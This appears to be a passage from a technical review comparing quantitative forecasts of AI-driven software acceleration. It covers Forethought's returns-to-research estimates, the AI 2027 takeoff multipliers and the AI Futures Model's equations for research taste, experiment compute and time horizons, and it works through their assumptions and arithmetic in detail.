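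| Post-training enhancements | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements, interpreted by judgement |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgement, using one measured rate |

The first correction changes the unit to parallel copies, because the threshold applies to software measured that way. It uses the same factor of two that shortens the software doubling time from six months to three.

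The second adds fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which the vision data leave out. Davidson and Houlden think techniques for faster thinking could matter a lot, but that returns might diminish steeply if the base model stays the same. They give no calculation for the 1.45, which is near the middle of the range Eth and Davidson allowed, from no increase to a doubling. Later data would support a slightly larger factor. If finished models improve 6× a year and pretraining alone improves 2.8×, the ratio of the continuous rates is about 1.7.

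However, this correction counts the output of post-training research but not the researchers who produce it. If the number of post-training researchers has grown faster than the number of vision researchers, as is likely in a young field, the increase in r should be smaller.

The third correction removes the contribution of growing experiment compute, because researchers could run more GPT-3-sized experiments every year in the past but can't in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are close to the size of frontier training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments they could run didn't rise. Experiments are also less of a bottleneck for post-training.

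The simulation's own equation provides a check on this cut, because it gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If both inputs had grown equally fast, compute would have produced half of past progress, and r should fall from 4 to 2. If useful experiment compute hadn't grown at all, r should stay at 4. A cut to 3 is right if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as the workforce. That ratio is possible, but Davidson and Houlden don't derive it from data.

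The fourth correction reduces the estimate the most. As hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that only work at the new scale. Each increase in scale may have made new easy discoveries possible, which would end if the stock of chips stayed fixed. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two records of progress in computer vision. OpenAI's ImageNet series holds accuracy fixed and shows efficiency doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI's estimate, from a statistical model covering systems of many sizes, shows it doubling every nine months. Multiplying by the ratio of the two doubling times, 9/16, reduces the estimate from 3 to 1.7.

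The two doubling times are measurements, but Davidson and Houlden's explanation for the gap between them is a guess. The studies also differ in method and in the years they cover, and Epoch AI's estimate would have been different with another statistical model. Holding accuracy fixed also differs from holding hardware fixed, because the compute needed for a given accuracy shrinks over time. Davidson and Houlden note that progress on a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster than the 16-month figure suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues, in later experiments on language models, attribute most past gains to inventions whose value grows with scale, which makes some correction of this kind hard to avoid.

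Eth and Davidson had used a single adjustment to account for both compute problems. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4 with growing hardware, which they halved to 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware. The August paper makes two separate adjustments that together multiply r by 0.42, a slightly larger reduction.

The last correction accounts for progress made before ASARA arrives. Returns diminish faster in most fields of technology than in software, and software may come to resemble those fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its ceiling and that r falls linearly to zero by then, by 0.17 per OOM. They expect about three OOMs of progress by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5.

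The starting value of r depends on how much progress comes before ASARA. If reaching ASARA took six more OOMs of progress instead of three, r would start at 0.7 and progress would slow immediately. The distance to the ceiling also seems slightly inconsistent. Davidson and Houlden's estimate, with a midpoint of 11 OOMs, counts from the arrival of ASARA, not from today. In a version of the simulation that begins before ASARA, they put the ceiling 14 OOMs away and start r at 1.7, so after three OOMs r would be 1.3, not 1.2.

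### The range from 0.4 to 3.6

Davidson and Houlden give r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This puts 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump therefore follows from the median and width they chose. With a median of 0.8 and the same ninefold range, the probability would be 40%.

The chosen range may be too narrow. The vision estimate alone is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. If the errors in the five corrections are independent and about equally large, the range allows for a typical error of about 27% in each. That is small for a factor like 9/16, which would be 1 if hardware explained none of the gap between the two vision studies.

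### The estimate without capability gains

The doubling of r for better models is the hardest correction to defend with data, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without it, counting only savings in runtime compute. They start again from 1.4 and adjust down, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces runtime compute by a factor of only two to four. That could halve r, and they settle on about 1. They then add techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as pruning, which brings r to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without capability gains.

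But this version leaves out all three downward corrections, which are for experiment compute, the scale of hardware and worsening returns. Its range of 1 to 2 is therefore comparable to the main estimate before those corrections (4), not after them (1.2). Reducing the range in the same proportion gives about 0.3 to 0.6.

That is well below the threshold. The downward corrections might be too large, or might apply less to runtime techniques, since pruning a model doesn't require a frontier-sized experiment. But anyone who accepts them for the main estimate should accept at least part of them here. The case for acceleration in Forethought's model then depends on better models being worth considerably more than extra copies.

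### Corrections missing from the three-month doubling time

The model's starting pace also includes the two upward corrections to r. Dividing a nine-month doubling time by 1.45 for post-training and by 2 for capability gives 3.1 months, close to the three months that Davidson and Houlden use. They then cut r from 4 to 1.2 but don't change the starting pace. Reducing it in the same proportion would give a doubling time of about ten months.

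One reason to expect r and the pace of software progress to move together is that r is a ratio with software growth as its numerator. Davidson and Houlden write that if r halves, the pace of software progress also halves, provided cumulative input grows as before. Whether a correction applies to both depends on its cause.

The reduction for experiment compute applies only to r. In the law of motion, the pace of progress depends on how much compute researchers have, not on how fast it is growing, so a halt in compute growth doesn't immediately change the pace. The effect comes later, as labour keeps growing and compute doesn't.

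The cut for hardware scale should also apply to the pace of software progress. If 7/16 of measured progress came from exploring new scales, that part would end once the scale stopped growing, whoever does the research. Software would then double every 5.3 months instead of every three. With the central estimate of an eightfold speed-up from ASARA, the first doubling would take about 20 days instead of 11. The slowdown might be gradual, because researchers would still be finding what works on their newest hardware. The eightfold estimate doesn't account for this slowdown, since most of the estimates behind it concern what additional labour would achieve.

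The three-month doubling time describes 2020 to 2024. If returns to software research (r) fall from 1.7 to 1.2 by 2030, the same growth in research input would then double software every 4.3 months. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this decline by choosing a cautious speed-up, because they expect earlier AI systems to have found the easy improvements. Applying the full correction to the doubling time as well would count some of the decline twice.

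With the hardware correction alone, an r of 1.2 fits a doubling time of five to six months better than one of three months. A modeller who rejects the correction could keep the three months but should also raise r. Removing the correction's factor of 9/16 would put r at about 2.1, assuming the same proportional loss from worsening returns.

### How long acceleration could last

In 2025, Ege Erdil (lead author of the idea-production study) and Matthew Barnett said they doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden contrast this with their own forecast of at least several orders of magnitude.

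The difference in r behind these two views can be small. Because r falls in a straight line in the simulation, it stays above 1 for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. With the ceiling 11 OOMs away, this gives:

| r when ASARA arrives | Progress before r falls to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 OOM |
| 1.2 | 1.8 OOMs |
| 1.7 | 4.5 OOMs |
| 3.6 | 7.9 OOMs |

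At Davidson and Houlden's median, acceleration ends after about two OOMs. Lowering r by 0.1 reduces this to one, and no evidence on r is nearly that precise. The forecast of several OOMs is still consistent with the model, because software keeps improving quickly after r drops below 1, although each doubling takes longer than the last. So part of the disagreement is about whether an "explosion" has to keep accelerating.

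The straight-line decline in returns is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. If many improvements require enormous experiments, returns could collapse far from the ceiling, and Erdil and Barnett's single OOM would look too high. If returns stay roughly constant until the last OOM, even an r of 1.2 would allow acceleration over most of the distance to the ceiling.

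A more general doubt is whether each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of software doublings, as the law of motion assumes. Eth and Davidson support this assumption partly with the history of manufacturing. The costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen at a steady rate with each doubling of cumulative production, for decades and over several orders of magnitude. But these examples measure production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson call the evidence mostly speculative or indirect. They think the assumption is more plausible than the main alternatives, but acknowledge that an error here could overturn their analysis.

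The time needed to train each new model slows the acceleration, but the threshold in Davidson and Houlden's equation stays at r = 1 because efficiency gains can also shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold efficiency gain allows training runs that take a third as long and use ten times as much effective compute.

### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues consider an earlier stage, in which people still do much of the research. They estimate that research productivity currently rises by about 9% per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, below a threshold of 15%. If these gains compound, productivity now doubles about every eight points and would have to double about every five to reach the threshold.

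Davidson and Houlden measure a gain in training efficiency and then have to judge how many extra copies it is worth, which is the hardest conversion in the Forethought papers. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this conversion, and its factor of two, by relating capability directly to research productivity. However, they depend on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and on an index that rises with additional training compute as well as with better software.

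Their 9% is consistent with an r of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI already does all the research, so labour grows in proportion to software. Today some tasks can only be done by people, which weakens that link, so the feedback can be too weak to sustain itself even if r for fully automated research is above 1. If the figure stayed low while AI did nearly all of the research, that would be much stronger evidence against Forethought's estimate.

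## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast of April 2025

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, makes little use of efficiency data, so it does not need Forethought's judgement of how many extra copies of an AI researcher a gain in training efficiency is worth. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then divide by how many times faster the research goes with AI's help.

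### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

The forecast starts in March 2027, when the scenario's fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has a "superhuman coder". This AI matches the company's best programmer at the coding involved in AI research and works 30 times as fast. OpenBrain can run 30 such agents for every human researcher with 5% of its compute. The forecast holds training compute fixed from then on and includes three more milestones.

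| Milestone | Ability | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 0 (15% chance) or about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 years |
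| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's staff would take to reach the next milestone if they had the superhuman coder but could not use it for research. In this thought experiment, the staff and chips stay the same, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the coder.

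The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI that equal one week with it. "Without AI" means that no system from after 2024 speeds up the work, so the baseline includes the AI tools of 2024. People may also use AI in a "static role" in the baseline, for example to generate training data.

The year 2024 is the cut-off for the tools, not the reference year for the pace of progress. Both sides of the comparison start with the same software and face equally hard problems. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland gives the example of an AI with a millionfold multiplier, which would still make little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits. The multipliers are therefore not interchangeable with Forethought's speed-up of 8, which is relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024.

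### From the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher

For the first interval, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what the coder might still lack:

| What is missing | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that need new training environments but no more compute | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that would take more compute to train | 30% | about 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | about 5 years |

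They summarise the last three cases as a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10.

Dividing 4 years by the coder's multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 years, which is how Lifland explains the method on the podcast. The actual simulation also lets the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 along the way. If it rises by a constant percentage for each human-only year of work completed, then

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

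where H is the human-only time and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the two milestones. For this interval, that is 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.40 years. The 15% chance of zero lowers the median to about 0.34 years, or four months, which matches the published date of July 2027. The same formula gives 0.30 years for the second interval and 0.16 for the third, again in line with the published medians. Each step is much harder for people than the last, but the multiplier grows faster than the difficulty.

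### How Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multipliers

The coder's multiplier comes from a list of specific speed-ups:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5–3 |
| Finding ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2–2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early | 1.2–2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 |
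| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8–1 |

The first factor is the largest. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if a team that normally has 20% of the compute got all of it, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the same increase in compute could make the team about five times as fast. Together the factors give 5.8, which they round down to 5.

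The same approach gives 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this as too high and prefer two estimates from surveys. One starts with a poll about working with a tenth of the compute. People who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time, so the loss from having less compute limits the gain from speed.

Six AI safety researchers answered the poll, and their median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research depends more on compute, and extrapolated it to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives a multiplier of about 7. Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly 8, but the adjustment to the poll matters more, since the original 60% would make it 14.

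The AI 2027 takeoff forecast then multiplies the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. It also applies a factor between 0.25 and 0.95 for the lack of diversity among copies, which brings the result to 26.

The other estimate starts from the 5× speed-up in the survey of five researchers that Forethought also uses. Doubling it for software, as Forethought does, and multiplying by 2.5 for the best researcher's ability gives about 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5. To get that factor, they asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company staffed by its best researchers would be than one staffed by its median researchers, and took the square root of the median answer, 6.25.

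The rejected estimate of 417 casts doubt on the coder's multiplier of 5, since both come from lists of separate effects. In the survey of five, multiplying the estimates for each effect also gave a higher figure than the direct answer, by a factor of nearly three. If the coder's multiplier is too high by the same factor, it should be about 2. Work that would take humans alone four years would then take almost nine months instead of five.

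The two highest multipliers depend on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the survey of eight, the best researchers' taste alone made progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researchers' taste did. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which raises the multiplier by a factor of 3.25², or about 10, from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 for superintelligence is a rough estimate.

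One objection is that if a tenth of today's research time goes to work that AI can't speed up, the multiplier can't exceed 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better experiments produce more progress even if each one takes just as long. Their reply is right in principle, but the estimate extrapolates from differences between people to abilities far beyond the human range.

### Where efficiency rates still enter

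The forecast uses measured efficiency when it doubles 5× to 10×, a step that assumes training compute and software each supplied half of past progress. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, makes the same assumption in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A companion forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive also gives algorithms and compute equal weight.

Measured rates put software's share of the growth in effective compute at around one half, between 43% and 62%. Physical training compute has grown about 4× a year, and estimates of software progress run from 2.8× a year for pretraining to Ho's best guess of 10×. Using the survey of five, the multiplier is 29 at the lower share and 20 at the higher. This difference is small compared with the survey's own spread, so a better efficiency series would hardly improve the forecast.

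Efficiency has a more direct role in a simulation that Lifland programmed in early 2024. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has randomly drawn times for design, programming, running and analysis, in weeks at 2023 speeds, and an expected algorithmic-efficiency multiplier. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. A research team with taste T looks at T random experiments and picks the one with the best efficiency multiplier for the working time it requires.
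2. The team designs and programs the experiment, runs it and analyses the result. Each team can have up to three experiments running at once.
3. The experiment's multiplier raises total algorithmic efficiency, and with it effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute speeds up every stage of later experiments except the running time.

Suppose a typical experiment improves efficiency by 2%. Doubling efficiency then takes 35 experiments, so an eight-month doubling time means completing about one a week. A modeller could use the efficiency record to calibrate the gain per experiment and the frequency of experiments together, though many combinations would fit it equally well.

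Lifland chose the simulation's constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable. His notes mention fitting the model to Epoch AI's curves only as an idea. He also set by hand how much each gain in effective compute speeds up research, so the simulation requires much the same judgement as the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the approach promising but say they haven't had time to explore it in detail.

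### What the method gains and loses

A forecast built on milestones doesn't need a unit for measuring software, so it avoids the conversions that Forethought's model requires. It can also include advances that no amount of compute could replace. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of chess, where billions of years of study would not make Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, as good as the best programs. If old training methods can never reach some new capability, its compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore consider Forethought's factor of two for better models too small.

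Returns to research still enter the forecast through the later human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI matching OpenBrain's median researcher will have taken 10 years of research at 2025 staffing, and that people would need 5 more years to build one that matches the best researcher. Total research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap from there to the superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which adds the forecast's 19 years.

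In the first of these steps, 0.58 doublings of total research make the AI's work about five times as valuable, which is 2.3 doublings. The implied r is therefore about 4, compared with Forethought's 1.2. The two values can be compared despite their different units. In Forethought's equations, each doubling of a fixed team's cumulative work doubles S four times, and each of those doublings multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.3, so the multiplier doubles 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, times.

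However, the simulated intervals imply an r below 4. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, the multiplier rises tenfold while total research grows 2.25-fold, which gives an r of about 2.8. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, later gives 2.77 for one part of the forecast and 1.56 for another. Both values exceed Forethought's median for r, and Forethought gives only about a 20% probability to a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median.

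Because the method avoids efficiency data, its human-only times cannot be checked against the historical record. The efficiency record comes from years in which staff and chips both grew, while the thought experiment holds both fixed and concerns abilities that no AI has yet had. AXRP quotes Lifland as calling the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to even ask about them.

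Measured efficiency gains are most closely linked to the forecast if the missing skills take more compute to train. Five years of progress at 2.8× a year would cover a compute gap of about 170×, and at 6× a year a gap of about 7,800×. But Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how large a gap they expect, and a frozen team would progress more slowly than the measured rates.

Any error in human-only time carries over to the forecast. The 80% interval for the second step is 2.3 to 380 human-only years, which the formula converts to two weeks to six years. (The supplement gives the upper end as 56 years, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since its date range for the milestone ends in 2034.) Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as certain.

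Forecasters from the company FutureSearch disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about the multipliers. They estimated that the second step would take humans alone 11.5 years rather than 19, but expected it to actually take one year rather than 0.3. Their estimates imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 64, although the two FutureSearch estimates may not be consistent with each other.

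Researchers can in principle measure a multiplier by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it, but this is becoming harder. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, worked at METR when he recorded the interview. He says METR can no longer measure the speed-up properly because nobody wants to give up AI tools.

### What the authors later changed

The largest error that AI Futures Project found was in the companion forecast, which assumed that an AI that doubles research speed also permanently doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, even though improvements become harder to find. The takeoff forecast avoids this error because its human-only times are meant to include diminishing returns. According to the project, correcting the error and lowering the estimates of how much earlier AIs help delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years.

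In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. AI Futures Project's new model, released the same month, renames the multiplier "uplift" and replaces the human-only times with estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly ideas become harder to find. In August 2026, the project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the scenario begins in 2025, which, unlike the multipliers for later in the scenario, described AI systems that already existed.

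## The AI Futures Model, December 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and now maintain it with Brendan Halstead. Like Davidson's and Forethought's models, it has a software level, but whether progress accelerates in it depends mostly on AI's research taste.

The model applies the same equations to three stages. First, AI takes over coding until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC), meaning that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than lose it. The AI's research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research.

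### Effective compute as a measure of the frontier

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote out the main equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* after talking to the modellers. Effective compute at time t is the training compute that today's training process would need to produce a model as capable as the frontier model of time t:

E(t) = training compute × S(t)

S is 1 today. If a developer in 2028 trains its best model with 100 times today's compute, and today's process would need 2,000 times today's compute to match that model, then S is 20. The definition compares old software with a new frontier model, so S measures the frontier capability gain. It doesn't depend on how much compute the software of 2028 would need to reproduce a model from today. Davidson's 2020-FLOP works the same way with an earlier reference year.

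AI Futures Project has since become less comfortable with this unit. In its August 2026 update, it points out that measuring the compute needed for "equal capability" requires first choosing a measure of capability. It also says the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability is increasingly fraught. The model's website now shows Epoch AI's capabilities index by default. The conversion sets today's effective compute at 161 points and its current growth at 15 points a year, with the same number of points for every order of magnitude. Because the index is therefore linear in the logarithm of effective compute, the frontier gain and the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability are always the same factor, and the index doesn't help distinguish them.

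### The rate of software progress

The model takes the growth rate of S in 2024 as an input. Kwa lists this rate among the settings that can greatly lengthen the time from an AC to superintelligence. In May 2025, Lifland collected evidence on such a rate in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, 2025). His best guess was 6.3× a year, a doubling every four and a half months. He made this estimate for a revision of AI 2027's timelines forecast, so the later model's setting may differ.

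| Evidence | Held fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Score on MMLU | over 2.8× |
| Qwen models on broad knowledge and science tests | Score | 3–10× |
| Qwen models on mathematics and coding | Score | over 10× |
| Qwen models of equal training compute | Training compute | about 4× (1–10×) |
| Post-training enhancements of 2020–2024, combined | Training compute | about 10× |

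He also compares Chinchilla with Qwen-14B, which came close to Chinchilla's MMLU score 18 months later with 2.3 times less compute. He puts the efficiency gain at about 2.8× a year, but these figures give 1.7×. The low-end estimate comes from a statistical method in which software accounts for only 5% to 40% of progress. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, as Lifland assumes, that share implies software growth of 1.1× to 2.7× a year.

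Lifland combines these estimates into roughly 4×, then raises that to the power of 4/3, giving about 6.3×, to account for inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow. He says he is highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment. There is also little evidence of the kind relevant to this model's S, because only two rows hold compute fixed. One of them comes from a single company's models, and Lifland puts very little weight on the other.

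The addition also causes problems later, because such gains depend on larger training runs. Lifland expected training compute growth to fall from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. If a quarter of measured software growth depends on scale, most of that quarter should disappear as compute growth slows.

### How the rate fixes the research equation

In Kwa's summary, software follows the usual law of motion:

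dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The growth rate of software at the reference date sets the scale of research effort. There is no separate constant and S is 1 at that date, so research effort must equal the growth rate, which is 1.84 (the natural logarithm of 6.3) on Lifland's estimate.

β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, then follows from how fast research effort was growing. On a steady path it is the growth of research effort divided by the growth of S. A rough reconstruction shows how the numbers fit together. Lifland put the growth of the research workforce, adjusted for quality, at 50% a year, a continuous rate of 0.41. The continuous rate for compute is 1.50. The model raises parallel labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65, to allow for diminishing returns. If labour and compute have equal weight, then

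growth of research effort = ½ × 0.5 × 0.41 + ½ × 0.65 × 1.50 ≈ 0.59

β = 0.59 / 1.84 ≈ 0.32

A formula in a footnote to the December post implies a β of 0.315. The equal weights are only an illustration, so the close match may be partly luck. But β depends heavily on the measured efficiency gain. Replacing 6.3× a year with the 2.8× from the pretraining studies, and keeping the other inputs the same, would raise β to 0.57.

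It also shows why the model doesn't simply extrapolate today's rate. If compute growth drops to 1.55× a year and staff growth to 10%, as Lifland expected from the end of the decade, research effort would grow at about 0.17. Without help from AI, software growth would then settle at around 1.7× a year.

### Coding labour, experiments and research taste

Research effort is the product of research taste and "experiment throughput", the amount of experimental work done. The model calculates research effort in four steps.

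1. It divides coding into a continuous range of tasks of increasing difficulty. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute. People and AI coders each go where they add most, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones only people can do hold back the rest.
2. It takes the square root of total coding labour, as a penalty for parallel work.
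3. It combines this labour with experiment compute, again as imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, a little below the value of 1 in Forethought's simulation.
4. It multiplies the result by the company's average research taste.

The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. AI's taste rises by a constant number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of the chosen experiments by the same factor. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, so average taste rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on its judgement.

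The table works out a few cases from these exponents, with equal weight on coding labour and experiment compute.

| Change | Effect on research effort |
|---|---|
| AI does half of all coding tasks, at negligible cost | 1.3× |
| AI does nine tenths of them, at negligible cost | 2.2× |
| Ten times the experiment compute | 2.0× |
| A thousand times the coding labour | 4.5× |
| Everyone has the taste of the 99.9th percentile | 3.7× |

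In the model, giving everyone excellent research taste would speed up research nearly as much as a thousandfold increase in coding labour. But this comparison depends heavily on the weights. The modellers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2× to 201×.

These multiples are relative to a present-day company where people work without AI. An AI counts as an AC if, using 5% of such a company's compute, it would get as much coding done as all the company's human programmers. With Lifland's median settings in December, AI was already making software research as a whole 1.1 times as fast.

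Kwa objected to the way the model averages researchers' taste. He suspects that the very best researchers contribute more than a plain mean implies, because they set directions for everyone else. The modellers agreed that the mean was a simplification and said they had run out of time to replace it. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI judgement.

### What the software level multiplies

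S multiplies training compute and nothing else directly. A company splits its chips between training, experiments and AI coders in shares that the modeller sets in advance, and better algorithms do not enlarge the experiment share. For AI coders, the output per unit of runtime compute on a given task is

output per unit of compute ∝ (E / E₀)^s

where E₀ is the effective compute at which AI first managed the task. If s is 1, a hundredfold rise in effective compute makes AI coders a hundred times as productive on the same chips. If s is ½, it makes them ten times as productive.

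This is better than Davidson's single software level for training and running, because the saving in runtime compute has its own exponent. Oddly, though, a larger training run makes AI coders more productive per chip even without any new algorithm, because effective compute includes physical training compute. That is reasonable if a better model wastes less effort, but a larger model also takes more compute per token, and s has to cover both effects.

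Leaving experiments out is the more pessimistic choice. Whitfill and Wu's critics argued that a company could use an efficiency gain to run more experiments at the same level of capability. Kwa similarly argues that superhuman researchers might become skilled enough to get the same answer from a smaller experiment, or coordinate well enough to reduce the losses from parallel work. The reply was that separate penalties for people and AI would be better. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, his personal takeoff forecast is somewhat faster than the model's.

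Kwa also asked why the model fixes the shares of compute when a company would presumably choose the best split. The modellers had found "best" hard to define. A company aiming only for the highest effective compute at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until some date, then switch entirely to training. The modellers conceded that in a well-run company, moving one chip from coding to experiments should not change the pace of progress, and one of them bet that in the model it does.

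### From time horizons to effective compute

The research equation determines how fast effective compute grows, but not how much of it an AC requires. Davidson based his requirement on comparisons with the brain. The December version of the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, in four steps:

1. Simulate the past growth of effective compute as if people had done all the research.
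2. Match each AI system's time horizon to the effective compute at its release date.
3. Extrapolate the horizon as effective compute grows, until it reaches a length that the modeller thinks an AC would have.
4. Fit the S-shaped curve for coding so that it covers every task at that level of effective compute, and so that it reproduces today's speed-up from AI coding tools.

An error in the estimated software growth rate partly cancels out in the forecast. If the estimate is too high, the model overestimates how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes, but it also overestimates how fast effective compute will grow. This cancellation fails once compute growth slows, because the forecast then depends on how much of past growth came from software.

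The required horizon is one of the model's most disputed settings. Lifland's is around 130 working years. Kwa called even three years complete overkill for the amount of automation at which coding stops being the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and used a shorter requirement himself. How much this matters depends on whether doublings get easier. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, effective compute grows at a constant rate and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, which is Lifland's median for the current pace:

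| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 125 working years | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

The longer requirement adds two and a half years if doublings stay equally hard, but about six months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after another eight months.

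Kokotajlo and Lifland expect doublings of AI's time horizon to get easier. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which is most naturally read as having an infinite horizon. A trend that reaches infinity at some date must rise faster than an exponential.

A commenter replied that this describes how capability relates to METR's measure and doesn't show that an AC needs less capability. If the measure rises sharply near the end because of how METR defines it, the effective compute at which AI can do all coding doesn't change. One of the modellers answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an AC. That answer works if horizons and coding ability keep rising together. The evidence for that covers only tasks far shorter than three years, so the commenter seems right to me that the shape of the curve should count for less than it did in this version.

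Another critic doubted that effective compute belongs on the horizontal axis, because semiconductors improved along a straighter line against calendar time than against investment. AI horizons might do the same, at least until AI is close to automating coding. One reply asked why a massive change in investment would alter the trend but a moderate one wouldn't. Another cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two measures are hard to separate while both grow exponentially, the same difficulty Ho and Whitfill found with staff and compute.

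The commenter also complained that recent progress is temporary, doubting that developers could keep expanding reinforcement learning, human-written data and thinking time at the same pace. Lifland replied that he had allowed for this by choosing a doubling time slower than the recent trend. He also noted that the definition of an AC limits its compute, so a system that needed an enormous amount of compute to do all the coding wouldn't qualify.

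### Research taste or efficiency trends

Once AI does all the research, the modellers ask whether improving taste alone could make progress accelerate, with coding labour and compute held fixed. They call this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With fixed compute, effective compute grows only through S, so

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

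Progress speeds up if m is larger than β. The modellers track doublings of taste, so Eth and Davidson's formula for successive doubling times applies with r = m/β. Lifland's median values in December were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which give an r of 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The uncertainty is wide, as doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

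The value of m is based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various measures. Given the model's distribution of taste among people, an m of 0.248 corresponds to about 1.35 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. Greenblatt guessed 1.2 for professional ability in general.

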